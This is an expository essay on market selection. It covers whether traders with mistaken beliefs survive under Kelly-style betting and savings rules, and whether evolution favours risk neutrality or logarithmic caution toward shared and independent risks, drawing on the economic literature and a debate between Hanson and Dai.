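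This can happen with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker who offers even odds. Suppose two traders have a relative risk aversion of 2 and must save the same fraction of their wealth. One knows the true probability and, being cautious, puts 55% on heads and 45% on tails. The other is equally cautious but believes the probability of heads is 69%. This mistake offsets the caution, so the trader puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, which is the Kelly bet. Before spending, the mistaken trader's wealth grows by 2.0% per toss and the accurate trader's by 1.5%.

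When traders follow constant investment rules, their survival depends on their bets, regardless of the beliefs behind them. Easley and colleagues show that, unless there is a tie, the trader whose division of money has the lowest relative entropy ends up with all the wealth. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) finds a similar pattern of offsetting errors. In its model, the traders who prosper are too pessimistic if they are risk neutral and too optimistic if they are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies. Their beliefs are most accurate under logarithmic utility.

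If the two traders can also choose how much to save, and each has a discount factor of 0.99, the accurate trader spends 1.0% of their wealth each period. The mistaken trader spends 2.4% because they expect larger gains from betting. This extra spending outweighs the advantage of the mistaken trader's better bets. The accurate trader's wealth grows by about 0.5% per toss, while the mistaken trader's shrinks by almost as much. The accurate trader wins again, as Sandroni's theorem implies for equally patient traders in a complete market.

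A trader with the best portfolio can also lose to one who saves more when everyone has accurate beliefs. For example, in the growing economy described earlier, with g at 2% and volatility at 3%, one trader might have logarithmic utility and another a relative risk aversion of 0.5, while both have a discount rate of 3%. Once the less risk-averse trader owns nearly everything, the logarithmic trader holds the portfolio with the highest expected logarithmic growth. That portfolio adds only about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of their wealth, because output is not very risky. The logarithmic trader spends 3% of their wealth each year and the other spends slightly less than 2%, so the logarithmic trader's wealth grows by 1% a year and the other's by 2%.

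The Kelly rule is therefore the best way to invest a given amount of savings, but it does not determine how much to save. Under Blume and Easley's winning rule for both decisions, a trader saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as any rival and divides those savings according to the true probabilities. An accurate trader with logarithmic utility will follow that rule if their discount factor is at least as high as every rival's saving rate. In the growing economy, a discount rate of 2% instead of 3% would let the logarithmic trader match the less risk-averse one, and any lower rate would let the logarithmic trader dominate.

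## When do traders with mistaken beliefs survive?

In a complete market with bounded output, an accurate trader drives out every equally patient rival who keeps making mistakes. Economists have found several exceptions to this result. A mistaken belief leads a trader into bets that lose money on average, but it can also lead them to save more than an accurate trader would, or to take more of the risks that earn higher average returns. These gains never make up for the losses under the theorem's assumptions, but they sometimes do when an assumption fails.

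### Overconfident traders who bear more risk

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann wrote two papers on traders with mistaken beliefs. In the first paper's model (1990), some investors' opinions swing unpredictably, which makes an asset's price risky even if its dividends are safe. Rational investors with short horizons do not bet heavily against a wrong price, because the error may grow before they have to sell. If the mistaken investors are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset than rational investors do and can earn a higher average return.

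A higher average return does not guarantee survival, as the example of gamblers who staked too much shows. The second paper (1991) examined wealth growth. Suppose stocks return an average of 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, with a volatility of 20%, and all investors have a relative risk aversion of 3 and spend the same fraction of their wealth. An investor who knows these figures puts a third of their wealth in stocks, which adds 1.1 points a year to its logarithmic growth. An overconfident investor who thinks the volatility is 14% puts about two-thirds in stocks, which adds 1.8 points. The Kelly allocation, which maximizes logarithmic growth, is 100% stocks, so overconfidence offsets some of the investor's caution. Anyone who estimates the volatility at between about 9% and 20% outgrows the accurate investor. Those with lower estimates borrow so much to buy stocks that their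 wealth grows more slowly than the accurate investor's.

This model fixes returns from outside. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, object that mistaken traders may affect prices even when they have little wealth. In their own model, trading determines prices. Two traders with the same relative risk aversion, θ, and equal starting wealth trade a stock that pays a single dividend at a distant date, and they consume only then. The expected dividend grows over time, with volatility σ. If the mistaken trader overestimates yearly growth by x times σ², it follows from the model's formulas that the ratio of their final wealth to the accurate trader's typically grows with the length of the wait at a yearly rate of

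σ²[(θ − 1)x − x²/2]/θ

This is positive if x is between 0 and 2(θ − 1). With θ = 3 and a volatility of 15%, a trader who overestimates growth by less than 9 percentage points a year eventually ends up with almost everything. With logarithmic utility, the range is empty, so the mistaken trader always vanishes.

Optimists win here partly because they cannot spend anything before the final date. If they could, and all traders had the same discount rate and the same constant relative risk aversion, the optimists would lose more from their extra spending than they gained from their better portfolio, as in the previous section.

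### When traders cannot bet on their disagreement

Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that selection can also fail in an incomplete market. Suppose the only asset turns each dollar into $1.20 in a good year and 90 cents in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Two traders both have a relative risk aversion of 2 and a discount factor of 0.97. The accurate one spends 2.9% of their wealth each year. The other thinks only 40% of years are good and spends just 1.5% out of worry about the future. Both earn the same return, so the pessimist's wealth grows 1.4% a year faster. If they start with equal wealth, the pessimist is more than 1,000 times as rich after 500 years.

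If the two could also bet on whether next year will be good, the pessimist would bet too much on bad years, and the pessimist's consumption would shrink by about 1% a year relative to the accurate trader's. Without a contract for such bets, the pessimist avoids these losses but still saves more.

Whether optimism or pessimism helps a trader survive depends on preferences. With relative risk aversion below 1, people save more when they expect high returns, so an optimist would win. With logarithmic utility, both traders would spend 3% of their wealth and keep their shares of the total.

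Limits on borrowing can also make a market incomplete. In *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Rieger (2018) models a market where borrowers must put up collateral and finds in numerical simulations that traders with mistaken beliefs survive. The traders in this model also have a kind of preference that can let those with mistaken beliefs survive even in a complete market, so the result does not isolate the effect of collateral.

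### Risk aversion that rises without limit

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, return to complete markets and let traders consume throughout. Their two traders have the same utility function and discount rate but different beliefs. They prove that the trader with less accurate beliefs vanishes if either total output or relative risk aversion is bounded. If neither is bounded, that trader may survive.

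As disagreement accumulates, an extra dollar must become increasingly valuable to the mistaken trader relative to the accurate one. With constant relative risk aversion, the accurate trader's consumption must therefore keep growing relative to the mistaken trader's. If relative risk aversion keeps rising with consumption, a small proportional difference in their consumption can be enough.

Suppose one trader knows that a coin is fair, another believes it lands heads 60% of the time, and output grows by 2% per toss. Each starts by consuming $20,000, and their relative risk aversion rises in proportion to consumption, from 2 at $20,000 to 20 at $200,000. After 500 tosses, 250 of them heads, the accurate trader consumes about $100,000 more than the mistaken one. But output is then nearly $800 million, so each consumes almost exactly half. If both had logarithmic utility instead, the accurate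 trader would consume 27,000 times as much as the mistaken one.

These preferences are implausible, because a trader who had them would refuse a fair coin toss that risked $10,000 of consumption, however large the prize, even while consuming hundreds of millions. Kogan and colleagues' examples show where the theorem fails to hold, but they give little reason to expect mistaken traders to survive in practice.

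### Very many small traders

Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, keeps output bounded and gives all traders the same discount factor and relative risk aversion, θ, but replaces the few traders with a continuum, each with a negligible share of the wealth.

In the main example, "unskilled" traders each hold a fixed belief about a coin, and together their beliefs cover every possible bias. "Skilled" traders start out treating every bias as equally likely and learn by Bayes's rule. After t tosses, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's is roughly proportional to

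t^[½(1 − 1/θ)]

The skilled group dominates if θ is above 1 and vanishes if θ is below 1. If θ is exactly 1, both groups survive. Most unskilled traders think prices are wrong and expect to profit from them. When θ is below 1, this expectation makes them save more than the skilled traders do. The shift is slow. When the number of tosses rises a hundredfold, the ratio rises about 3.2-fold if θ is 2 and falls tenfold if θ is 0.5.

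Even traders with correct beliefs can vanish in this way. Suppose the coin's bias is first drawn at random, with every value equally likely. The skilled traders then have exactly the right beliefs, but they still lose if θ is below 1. The winners are the unskilled traders whose fixed beliefs are closest to the actual bias, and nobody could have identified them in advance. Prices still become accurate, because the winners' beliefs fit the coin. Massari finds that the same saving motive exists in markets with a few traders, but there the best-fitting belief takes over so quickly that the effect cannot drive anyone's share to zero.

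### Separating caution from willingness to wait

Many models of asset prices use recursive preferences, which separate dislike of gambles from dislike of uneven consumption over time. In these preferences, relative risk aversion, θ, still describes attitudes to gambles, but there is a second parameter, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. It is how many percentage points a person's planned consumption growth rises when the return on saving rises by one point. Standard utility forces ψ to equal 1/θ.

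Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, a paper published in 2020, studied two traders who share such preferences and disagree about economic growth. The market is complete. To find out whether a trader survives, Borovička supposes that the trader has lost almost everything and asks whether their wealth would then grow faster than the other's. Three channels matter:

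- An optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns the extra return that it pays on average.
- A more extreme portfolio is more volatile, which lowers logarithmic growth.
- A trader who expects high returns saves more if ψ is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the paper, gives exact formulas. Suppose output volatility is 2%, relative risk aversion is 5, and one trader estimates growth correctly while the other overestimates it by half a percentage point a year. The table shows how much faster wealth grows for a trader who has almost none than for the trader who owns the rest, in percentage points a year.

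| Channel | Poor optimist, ψ = 1.5 | Poor accurate trader, ψ = 1.5 | Poor optimist, standard utility (ψ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | +0.500 | +0.750 | +0.500 |
| Volatility | −0.225 | −0.025 | −0.225 |
| Saving | +0.563 | +0.063 | −0.900 |
| Total | +0.838 | +0.788 | −0.625 |

With ψ = 1.5, whichever trader becomes poor recovers, so both survive. The poor optimist borrows to hold risky assets worth 3.5 times their wealth, and saves more because they expect high returns. If the optimist owns nearly everything, the risky asset is overpriced, and the poor accurate trader profits by selling it short. Under standard utility, the optimist's portfolio still does better than the accurate trader's, but the optimist spends so much more that they do not survive.

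With ψ still at 1.5, the outcome depends on relative risk aversion:

- Below 0.39, one trader takes everything and luck decides which, because a trader who falls behind gambles heavily and usually loses more.
- Between 0.39 and 1.45, the accurate trader dominates.
- Between 1.45 and 10.7, both survive.
- Above 10.7, the optimist dominates. Cautious traders bet little against each other, so mistakes cost little, while the reward for holding risky assets is large.

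QuantEcon proves that both traders can survive only if θ is greater than 1/ψ. A value of ψ above 1 helps but is not always necessary. Borovička finds that the results also hold when output is steady rather than growing, as long as the traders can bet on some public event such as a coin toss. In that economy, both survive if ψ is greater than 1 + 1/θ, however large the mistake.

Borovička notes that much asset-pricing research uses parameter values in the range where both traders survive. Economists adopted those values largely because they help models match asset prices, so they are only indirect evidence about how people save. Still, this exception is a more serious challenge to market selection than the previous ones because it doesn't require missing markets or extreme caution. It also explains why being rare helps a trader. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality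 in Financial Markets*, assumes that rational and less rational traders each benefit when the other type is common, which allows them to coexist.

### Competition between learning rules

Most of the mistaken traders discussed so far never learn. Easley and colleagues compare learning rules in a complete market where everyone saves at the same rate and each outcome has a fixed probability. A trader's regret is the gap between the logarithm of their wealth and the logarithm of the wealth they would have reached with the best fixed division of money, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret rule makes average regret per period fall towards zero, however outcomes arise.

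The difference between two traders' regret equals the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth, apart from a constant that depends on their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount, so low average regret does not guarantee survival.

A Bayesian learner with a short list of possible probabilities does very well if the list contains the truth. With three candidates given equal weight, the learner always has at least a third as much wealth as a trader who knew the truth from the start and began equally rich. The regret of good no-regret rules grows with the logarithm of time, so the wealth share of a trader using one shrinks toward zero against such a Bayesian. The learner in the previous section who began by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely was following one of these no-regret rules.

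If the truth is missing from the list, however, the Bayesian settles on the closest candidate, keeps losing and eventually vanishes against any no-regret learner, though this can take a long time. Suppose a fair coin lands heads half the time, but the Bayesian has settled on 55%. If both traders start with equal wealth, the Bayesian stays ahead of the learner from the previous section for about 590 tosses. If the Bayesian has settled on 51% instead, the lead lasts about 24,000 tosses.

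In theory, a Bayesian who makes small errors in updating also fails to survive. Easley and colleagues consider a learner who randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight, with errors that average zero. These errors compound, so old evidence gradually loses weight and the learner never becomes certain. With errors of 1%, however, evidence takes about 14,000 tosses to lose half its weight, so the resulting losses could be extremely small.

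A changing environment is a greater danger. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time for 1,000 tosses and 40% of the time after that, and the Bayesian's list contains both rates. By the time of the change, the odds in favour of 60% are typically about 10³⁵ to one. The learner needs about another 1,000 tosses to return to even odds, and bets the wrong way until then. Some no-regret rules adapt much faster.

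Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to every candidate's weight after toss t and then rescaling the weights. After 1,000 tosses, the discarded candidate still has a weight of about one in a million, so the learner needs only about 170 tosses to recover. If the coin never changes, the additions shrink so quickly that the total loss they cause stays bounded, and the learner survives even against an informed trader. In case the list of candidates omits the truth, they suggest running a no-regret rule alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian rule falls too far behind.

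Traders who copy successful traders can fall far behind them. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers a trader who always adopts the beliefs of whoever is currently richest. Suppose the others are the two equally mistaken traders from the previous section, who believe that a fair coin lands heads 60% and 40% of the time and keep overtaking each other. The copier switches only after the new leader has pulled ahead, so with each change the copier's wealth falls by a third relative to the leader's. After ten changes, a copier who started with as much wealth as the leader has only 1.7% as much. If output is steady and the lead keeps changing, a trader who instead adopts market prices as their beliefs dominates when everyone's relative risk aversion is above 1 and vanishes when it is below 1.

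### Influence on prices after the wealth has gone

Kogan and colleagues show that traders who lose their money can still influence prices, contrary to what Friedman's argument assumed. In a simple example, a stock pays a dividend between zero and $1 and costs half as much as a bond that pays $1. A newcomer with about 0.3% of all wealth then buys a claim to nearly the whole dividend in the one-in-a-million case where it is below a tenth of a cent, and to a tenth of a cent in every other case. This leaves the other traders with almost nothing in the worst case, so they value a safe payment far more highly, and the stock now costs a quarter as much as the bond.

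Traders with mistaken beliefs can also have a large effect on prices while holding little wealth. Suppose a stock will pay a single dividend in 100 years and would be priced at $100 if all traders had accurate beliefs. If they all underestimated the dividend's yearly growth by 4.5 percentage points, the price would be $1.11. In Kogan and colleagues' model with logarithmic utility, when both types trade, the market price is the harmonic mean of these two prices, weighted by each type's wealth. If the pessimists have only 1% of the wealth, the price is $53.

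A less accurate trader's influence on an asset's price depends on when the asset pays out. In *Market Selection*, Kogan and colleagues find that if relative risk aversion is bounded, such a trader eventually has no effect on the price of a contract that pays out after a fixed time. The prices of assets with distant payoffs can still reflect the trader's mistake.

Majumdar calculates how bonds are priced when a trader's error changes over time. Survival depends on the squared errors, but the trader's weight in the price of a distant bond depends on the errors themselves, so optimism and pessimism can cancel out in that weight. Persistent pessimism raises the weight because pessimists value safe future payments highly. In the main example, a trader with 5% of consumption starts out underestimating growth by 3.4 percentage points, and the error slowly fades. The trader eventually vanishes, but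 has a weight of 6.7% in the price of a 30-year bond. By the same formula, the weight is about 29% for a 1,000-year bond and approaches 100% at even longer maturities. The effect is small at ordinary maturities, lowering the interest rate on the 30-year bond by only 0.06 percentage points.

If the trader instead alternates between equal spells of optimism and pessimism that never fade, their share of consumption still shrinks toward zero. Their weight never settles as the bond's maturity increases, but keeps rising and falling. Even so, the interest rate on ever longer bonds converges to the rate that would hold if all traders had accurate beliefs.

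Traders can also survive without influencing prices. *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdijkova and Sciubba, 2012) studies consumers who dislike not knowing the probabilities they face. If total output carries no risk, they insure themselves fully against this uncertainty. They then behave like traders with correct beliefs, so they keep their wealth and leave long-run prices unchanged.

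## Does reproduction favour risk neutrality or caution?

A bettor who reinvests everything does best in the long run by acting as if they had logarithmic utility. Offspring multiply as reinvested money does, but natural selection need not favour the same degree of caution, because a family line has many members while a bettor has only one fortune. If each member takes a separate gamble, good and bad luck largely cancel out within the line.

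### One coin each, or one coin for everyone

Suppose two types of animal reproduce asexually and live for one generation. Cautious animals have 1.8 offspring each, on average. Gamblers have either one offspring or three, with equal probability.

If every gambler tosses its own coin, about half of a large population of gamblers has one offspring each and the other half has three, so the number of gamblers doubles every generation. Starting from equal numbers, gamblers outnumber cautious animals by 2.9 to one after ten generations and by about 38,000 to one after 100.

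If one coin toss per generation decides the outcome for all the gamblers, their population either triples or stays the same. After one good and one bad generation it has tripled, so its typical growth factor per generation is √3, or about 1.73. If 50 out of 100 generations are good, the gamblers end up only 2% as numerous as the cautious animals. The gamblers have a 24% chance of outnumbering the cautious animals after 100 generations, and a 1% chance after 1,000.

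Each gambler faces the same odds whether the risk is independent or shared. If it is independent, selection favours the gamble over any safe option that gives fewer than 2 offspring. If it is shared, selection favours any safe option that gives more than 1.73.

*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) credits Lewontin and Cohen with showing this difference in growth in 1969. The economist Arthur Robson worked out what it implies for preferences in 1996. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) restates his argument that selection favours risk neutrality towards independent risks to the number of offspring, and logarithmic utility towards shared ones.

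Many risks are partly shared. In that case,

long-run growth rate = the average, over all shared conditions, of ln(mean offspring under those conditions)

Suppose that each gambler has a 75% chance of three offspring in good generations and a 25% chance in bad ones, and otherwise has one. If good and bad generations are equally common, an individual who doesn't know which is coming still has a 50% chance of three. Gamblers average 2.5 offspring in good generations and 1.5 in bad ones, so their typical growth factor is √(2.5 × 1.5), or about 1.94. They now outgrow the cautious type, although their luck is still partly shared.

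Robson and Robalino point out that these preferences depart from the standard theory, in which only a person's own odds matter. An individual should also care whether others win and lose at the same time, even though selection depends only on how many descendants that individual leaves. Hanson suggested in 1997 that this might explain why people worry less about heart attacks and car accidents than about war, plague or ecological collapse.

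Independent risks average out only in large groups. Hintze and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, compared gambles with the same average payoff. Caution evolved only in populations of fewer than 1,000, or in larger ones split into groups of around 150, and only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on reproduction. They suggest competition for mates as an example of such a gamble. People whose ancestors lived in small bands might therefore have inherited some caution even about independent risks.

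### Sinn's proof

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn gave a formal proof for shared risks in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003). He first distinguished two ways a preference can win. A preference has higher *selective quality* than another if, with a probability approaching one, it leads to a larger population in the long run. It has *selective dominance* if, with a probability approaching one, the population of every rival with a strictly different preference shrinks to zero relative to its own. A type that always stayed exactly twice as numerous as its rival would have higher selective quality but not selective dominance.

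Let the members of population A maximise the expected logarithm of their number of offspring, while the members of population B choose in some other way. Let Q_A and Q_B be the growth factors of the two populations in a given generation. The proof runs as follows:

1. The logarithm of A's size divided by B's is a sum. It consists of a starting value, c, plus ln Q_A − ln Q_B for every generation.
2. On average, each generation adds at least γ + ε, where γ and ε are positive constants. After T generations, the expected value of the sum is at least c + (γ + ε)T.
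3. If the variance of each generation's term is at most δ, and generations are independent, the variance of the sum is at most δT.
4. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that a random quantity lies far from its mean. Sinn applies it to the sum minus εT, which has an expected value of at least c + γT. Once c + γT is positive, the chance that this quantity is zero or less is at most δT/(c + γT)².
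5. That bound falls to zero as T grows. The probability that B's population is smaller than e^(−εT) times A's therefore approaches 1, and so B's share of the total shrinks to zero.

The printed paper puts the limit on variance in terms of the growth factors themselves, but the proof needs it for their logarithms.

In our example with a single coin, each generation adds an average of 0.038 to the logarithm of the cautious type's lead, with a variance of 0.30. By the inequality, gamblers have at most a 20% chance of being ahead after 1,000 generations. The true chance is about 1%, so the bound is loose, but it is enough for the proof.

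Sinn knew of no earlier proof of selective dominance for populations, although Breiman's 1961 theorem about gamblers is very similar.

Sinn also explains why the argument for maximising the average number of offspring fails. Gamblers whose outcomes all depend on the same coin tosses have a larger expected population than the cautious type at every date, but only because of a few extremely lucky histories. Such histories also raise the expected wealth of bettors who stake too much.

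The proof's most important assumption is that everyone in a population has the same luck in each generation. Sinn notes that if each member's luck were independent, a large population could be close to risk neutral. He suggests that this might help explain why some people risk their lives for their community, and why people leave most of their individual risks uninsured. But he accepts that missing insurance already has a powerful explanation, which is that insurers know less about the risks than their customers do.

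Sinn also assumes that luck in one generation is independent of luck in the next. Real droughts and epidemics can last more than one generation, but Algoet and Cover's theorem about investors suggests that the result does not depend on this assumption.

Finally, Sinn excludes any choice that could wipe out a whole population. A population with a 1% risk of extinction in every generation has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 generations, however fast it grows. Avoiding extinction therefore takes priority over growth. Logarithmic utility leads to the same choice, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The argument applies only to risks that threaten the whole population at once, since a large population can survive the deaths of individual members.

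### Lines that hedge their bets

Sinn compares populations whose members all make the same choice, but Heller and Nehama show that a population can grow faster when its members make different choices. If three-eighths of a line take the shared gamble between one offspring and three, and the rest take the safe 1.8, the line averages 1.5 offspring in bad generations and 2.25 in good ones. Its typical growth factor is 1.84, and after 100 generations it is usually about eight times as large as a line that always takes the safe option.

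A Kelly bettor does the same thing with money, staking part of a fortune and keeping the rest. An animal cannot split itself, so its lineage has to hedge by having some members gamble while others don't. Each animal can gamble with a probability of three-eighths. Alternatively, each can maximise its own offspring relative to the population's average, but that requires it to know what the others are doing.

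Heller and Nehama propose that members of a population differ in their attitudes to shared risk. They find that growth is close to the maximum if relative risk aversion is spread evenly between 0 and 2. In our example, animals with a relative risk aversion below about 0.74 would take the gamble. These animals would make up 37% of the population, which is almost exactly the best proportion for growth.

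This can last only if bold and cautious parents both keep having some offspring of each type. If each type bred true, they would form two separate lines, and the bold one would vanish as before. The result could explain why people vary in their attitudes to risk, but it does not show that an entirely bold line would survive.

### Offspring, food and wealth

People usually choose between gambles over food or money, rather than over numbers of children. A person who is risk neutral about offspring can still be cautious about food or money.

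Suppose the expected number of offspring equals the square root of the amount of food. One unit of food then gives one child, and nine units give three. An equal chance of one unit or nine provides five units on average but only two children, as many as a certain four units would give. If the risk is independent across individuals, selection therefore favours turning down the gamble for a sure 4.5 units. The gamble does worse because each extra unit of food adds less to expected offspring than the last. Robson and Robalino describe the curve that links food to expected offspring as the individual's utility function for such gambles.

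Shared risk adds further caution. If everyone in the line receives one unit or nine together, the typical growth factor is √3, which three units for certain would also give. It follows from Robson and Samuelson's formulas that

relative risk aversion to shared risk = relative risk aversion to independent risk + percentage rise in offspring when food rises by 1%

In this example, both terms on the right are 0.5, so relative risk aversion to shared risk is 1. If offspring rose in proportion to food, the terms would be 0 and 1. The individual would then be risk neutral about independent gambles over food but still have logarithmic utility for shared ones.

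Sinn assumes such proportionality when he moves from offspring to wealth, reasoning that resources limited the number of surviving young for most of evolutionary history. When a parent has plenty of resources, biology can limit fertility instead. He therefore expects relative risk aversion to be about 1 at low and moderate wealth and higher among the rich.

His title refers to Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change in weight, light or sound only when it exceeds a certain fraction of the existing level. The psychologist Gustav Fechner concluded that sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. Sinn was puzzled to find the same logarithmic curve in sensation and in risk preferences, and could not say whether the two had a common cause.

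The best attitude to independent risk can also change with the environment. Suppose that bold foraging gives an average of 2.2 offspring in wet generations and 1.4 in dry ones, while cautious foraging always gives 1.8. If wet and dry generations are equally common, a line that always forages boldly has a typical growth factor of 1.75. A line that can tell wet generations from dry ones, and forages boldly only in the wet ones, achieves 1.99. Robson and Robalino therefore expect selection to favour attitudes to risk that respond to local conditions.

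### Does the difference survive in continuous time?

In Robson's 1996 model, everyone reproduces once per generation and then dies. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) instead lets births and deaths occur continuously, and finds that the distinction between shared and independent risk can disappear.

Suppose that, ignoring deaths, births add either 1% or 5% a year to a population. If good and bad spells affect everyone and are equally common, long-run growth is 3% a year. If each individual's luck is instead independent and not inherited, half the population reproduces at each rate at any time, and growth is again 3% a year. Selection therefore favours the same attitude to shared and individual risk.

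Robson and Samuelson argue that this does not contradict the earlier result. A population that stays the same size for a generation has a continuous growth rate of 0%, and one that triples has a rate of 110%. The average of these rates is 55%, which multiplies the population by 1.73, while the average of the growth factors, 1 and 3, is 2. A shared gamble is as good as a guaranteed 1.73 and worse than a guaranteed 2, so it looks neutral or harmful depending on which average we compare it with.

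Robatto and Szentes find that selection still favours less tolerance of shared risk when an event causes an immediate drop in population. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto gave earthquakes and floods as examples of such events, and changes in the supply of food and water as examples of the gradual shocks to which the neutral result applies.

Shared disasters slow growth more than independent deaths with the same average risk. This is also why shared disasters raised the discount rate in Robson and Samuelson's earlier work.

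Their 2019 paper shows that age also matters. Robatto and Szentes's main model treats all ages alike, so newborns start reproducing at once. Robson and Samuelson instead suppose that females have no offspring before age M and a constant birth rate, μ, afterwards. If λ is the population's growth rate before deaths, then

μ = λe^(λM)

A higher birth rate raises growth less than proportionally, because the extra children take years to have children of their own. If M is 15 and women have 0.1 daughters a year, growth before deaths is 4.8% a year. If the birth rate instead alternates between 0.05 and 0.15 in long spells that affect everyone, growth averages 4.6%. If each woman faced the same variation independently, her line would grow at 4.8%, and after 1,000 years it would be about 12 times as large as a line whose members all faced the spells together.

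In this model, relative risk aversion towards shared variation in the birth rate is

[λM/(1 + λM)] × [(2 + λM)/(1 + λM)]

This is 0 when there is no delay and approaches 1, or logarithmic utility, when the delay is very long. With the numbers above it is 0.66. Since humans have a long childhood, this supports Robson's conclusion that selection favours extra caution about shared risks, though less than his original model implied.

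The result changes when a shock affects only one age group. Robson and Samuelson find that rare, small, shared shocks to fertility speed up growth if they strike the young and slow it down if they strike the old. In the simplest case, the dividing line between young and old is the average age of the population. Good conditions for the young speed up growth, which makes young individuals a larger share of the population, so more of them benefit. If income mainly affects fertility, young adults should seek shared risks to their income and older ones should avoid them.

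The stock market is a shared risk, so Robson and Samuelson suggest that people should move out of it as they age. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found that willingness to take risks falls with age, but another found no gradual reduction in the share of savings people hold in stocks, only some tendency for older people to sell all their stocks.

In an online appendix, Robatto and Szentes argued that evolution favours neutrality towards shared risk whatever the age structure. Robson and Samuelson reply that the two approaches give the same growth rate but compare it with different averages. They use the plain average of income. They interpret Robatto and Szentes's average as weighting each outcome by the number of people of the affected age alive when it occurs, which itself depends on the outcomes. The plain average seems the better guide to preferences because it is closer to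 what an individual could be offered instead of the gamble.

*Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) shows that a population grows faster if offspring tend to share their parents' luck than if risk is either fully independent or fully shared. Suppose the birth rates are again 1% and 5% a year, but offspring start with their parent's rate and each family line switches between the two once a century on average. Lucky lines then multiply before their luck changes, so the whole population grows by 4.2% a year instead of 3%. Selection could therefore favour gambles whose results pass from parent to child, such as an attempt to win good land.

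### Testing attitudes to shared risk

Robson and Robalino conclude that theory alone cannot settle the question, and they describe an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino (2024). Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned a fixed sum per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25.

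Participants did this once alone and once in one of three social versions:

- In the first, the participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and one laser fired at all of them.
- In the second, the participant chose only for themselves but could see the stacks of 30 others, and one laser again fired at everyone.
- The third was the same as the second, except that the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so they tended to win when the others lost.

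For any given number of boxes, a participant's own odds were the same in every version, so people who care only about their own odds should make the same choice in each.

Participants stacked an average of 19.5 boxes when alone. They took significantly less risk in both versions where they won and lost together with the others. In the hanging version they took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

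In the second version, people's choices affected nobody else, so a dislike of taking risks on behalf of others would not explain their caution there. Copying the stacks they could see would not explain the extra caution either, because it disappeared in the hanging version, where the others' stacks were also visible. A wish to keep up with other people would have made them less cautious, since it makes winning more valuable when others win too.

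The effect was small. Choices made alone implied an average relative risk aversion of about 0.26, and choices in the first social version implied about 0.012 more. Robson and Robalino compare this to the difference between men and women, but it is only about a fifth of a box. The theory predicts a much larger gap for risks that strike a whole population, but almost none for a group of 31, whose shared luck has a negligible effect on a large population. Oprea and Robalino's explanation is that people may have inherited a rule of thumb against sharing their luck with others, which they also apply in small groups.

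## Does winning in almost every history differ from winning on average?

Gamblers who all share the same luck can outnumber their rivals on average and still fall behind in nearly every history. In 2008, Hanson and two commenters on his Overcoming Bias post *Evolved Desires* argued over which of these counts as winning. Hanson relied on Sinn's proof and held that selection favours preferences that are logarithmic in a lineage's total success. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, replied that the winners will value their final share of the universe in proportion to the size of that share. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned Hanson's mathematics and his assumptions about risk.

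### A hundred offspring or a coin toss

Dai imagined asexual creatures that choose between two options in every period. The cautious option gives a creature 100 offspring. The risky option gives it either 1 or 1,000, with equal probability, and a single coin toss decides the outcome for everyone who takes the risk. A creature with logarithmic utility prefers the cautious option, because the base-10 logarithm of its number of offspring is 2 with that option and averages 1.5 with the gamble. But the gamble yields more offspring on average, 500.5 compared with 100.

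Suppose each type starts with one creature. After 10 periods, the risk-takers lead only if at least seven tosses have succeeded, which has a 17% chance of happening. If five have succeeded, the cautious creatures outnumber them by 100,000 to one. After 100 periods, the risk-takers need at least 67 successes to lead, and the chance of that is 0.04%.

Yet their expected number is always higher than that of the cautious creatures, by a factor of about 10 million after 10 periods and about 10⁷⁰ after 100. About 90% of their expected number after 100 periods comes from the one history in which every toss succeeds, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

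### Does a long future make every goal logarithmic?

Hanson argued that a creature's final goal hardly affects the risks it should take now. Suppose a creature cares only about the size of its lineage in a trillion years, and U is the utility it attaches to that size. The final size is the product of the growth factors r₁, r₂ and so on, over N periods. Hanson wrote

U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N)

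where u is the creature's preference over growth in a single period. He claimed that for most choices of U, u approaches the logarithm as N becomes large.

Dai's example shows that this is wrong for U(x) = x. If the tosses are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. A creature that wants the largest expected number of descendants should therefore take the risk in every period, whether there is one period left or 3,000. The equation holds in general only if U is logarithmic.

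The same is true of every utility function with constant relative risk aversion. If that number is θ and is not 1, expected utility is

E[r₁^(1−θ)] × E[r₂^(1−θ)] × … × E[r_N^(1−θ)] / (1 − θ)

The creature can choose the best option for each period separately, so N makes no difference. In Dai's example, creatures take the risk every time if θ is below about 0.79 and never if it is higher.

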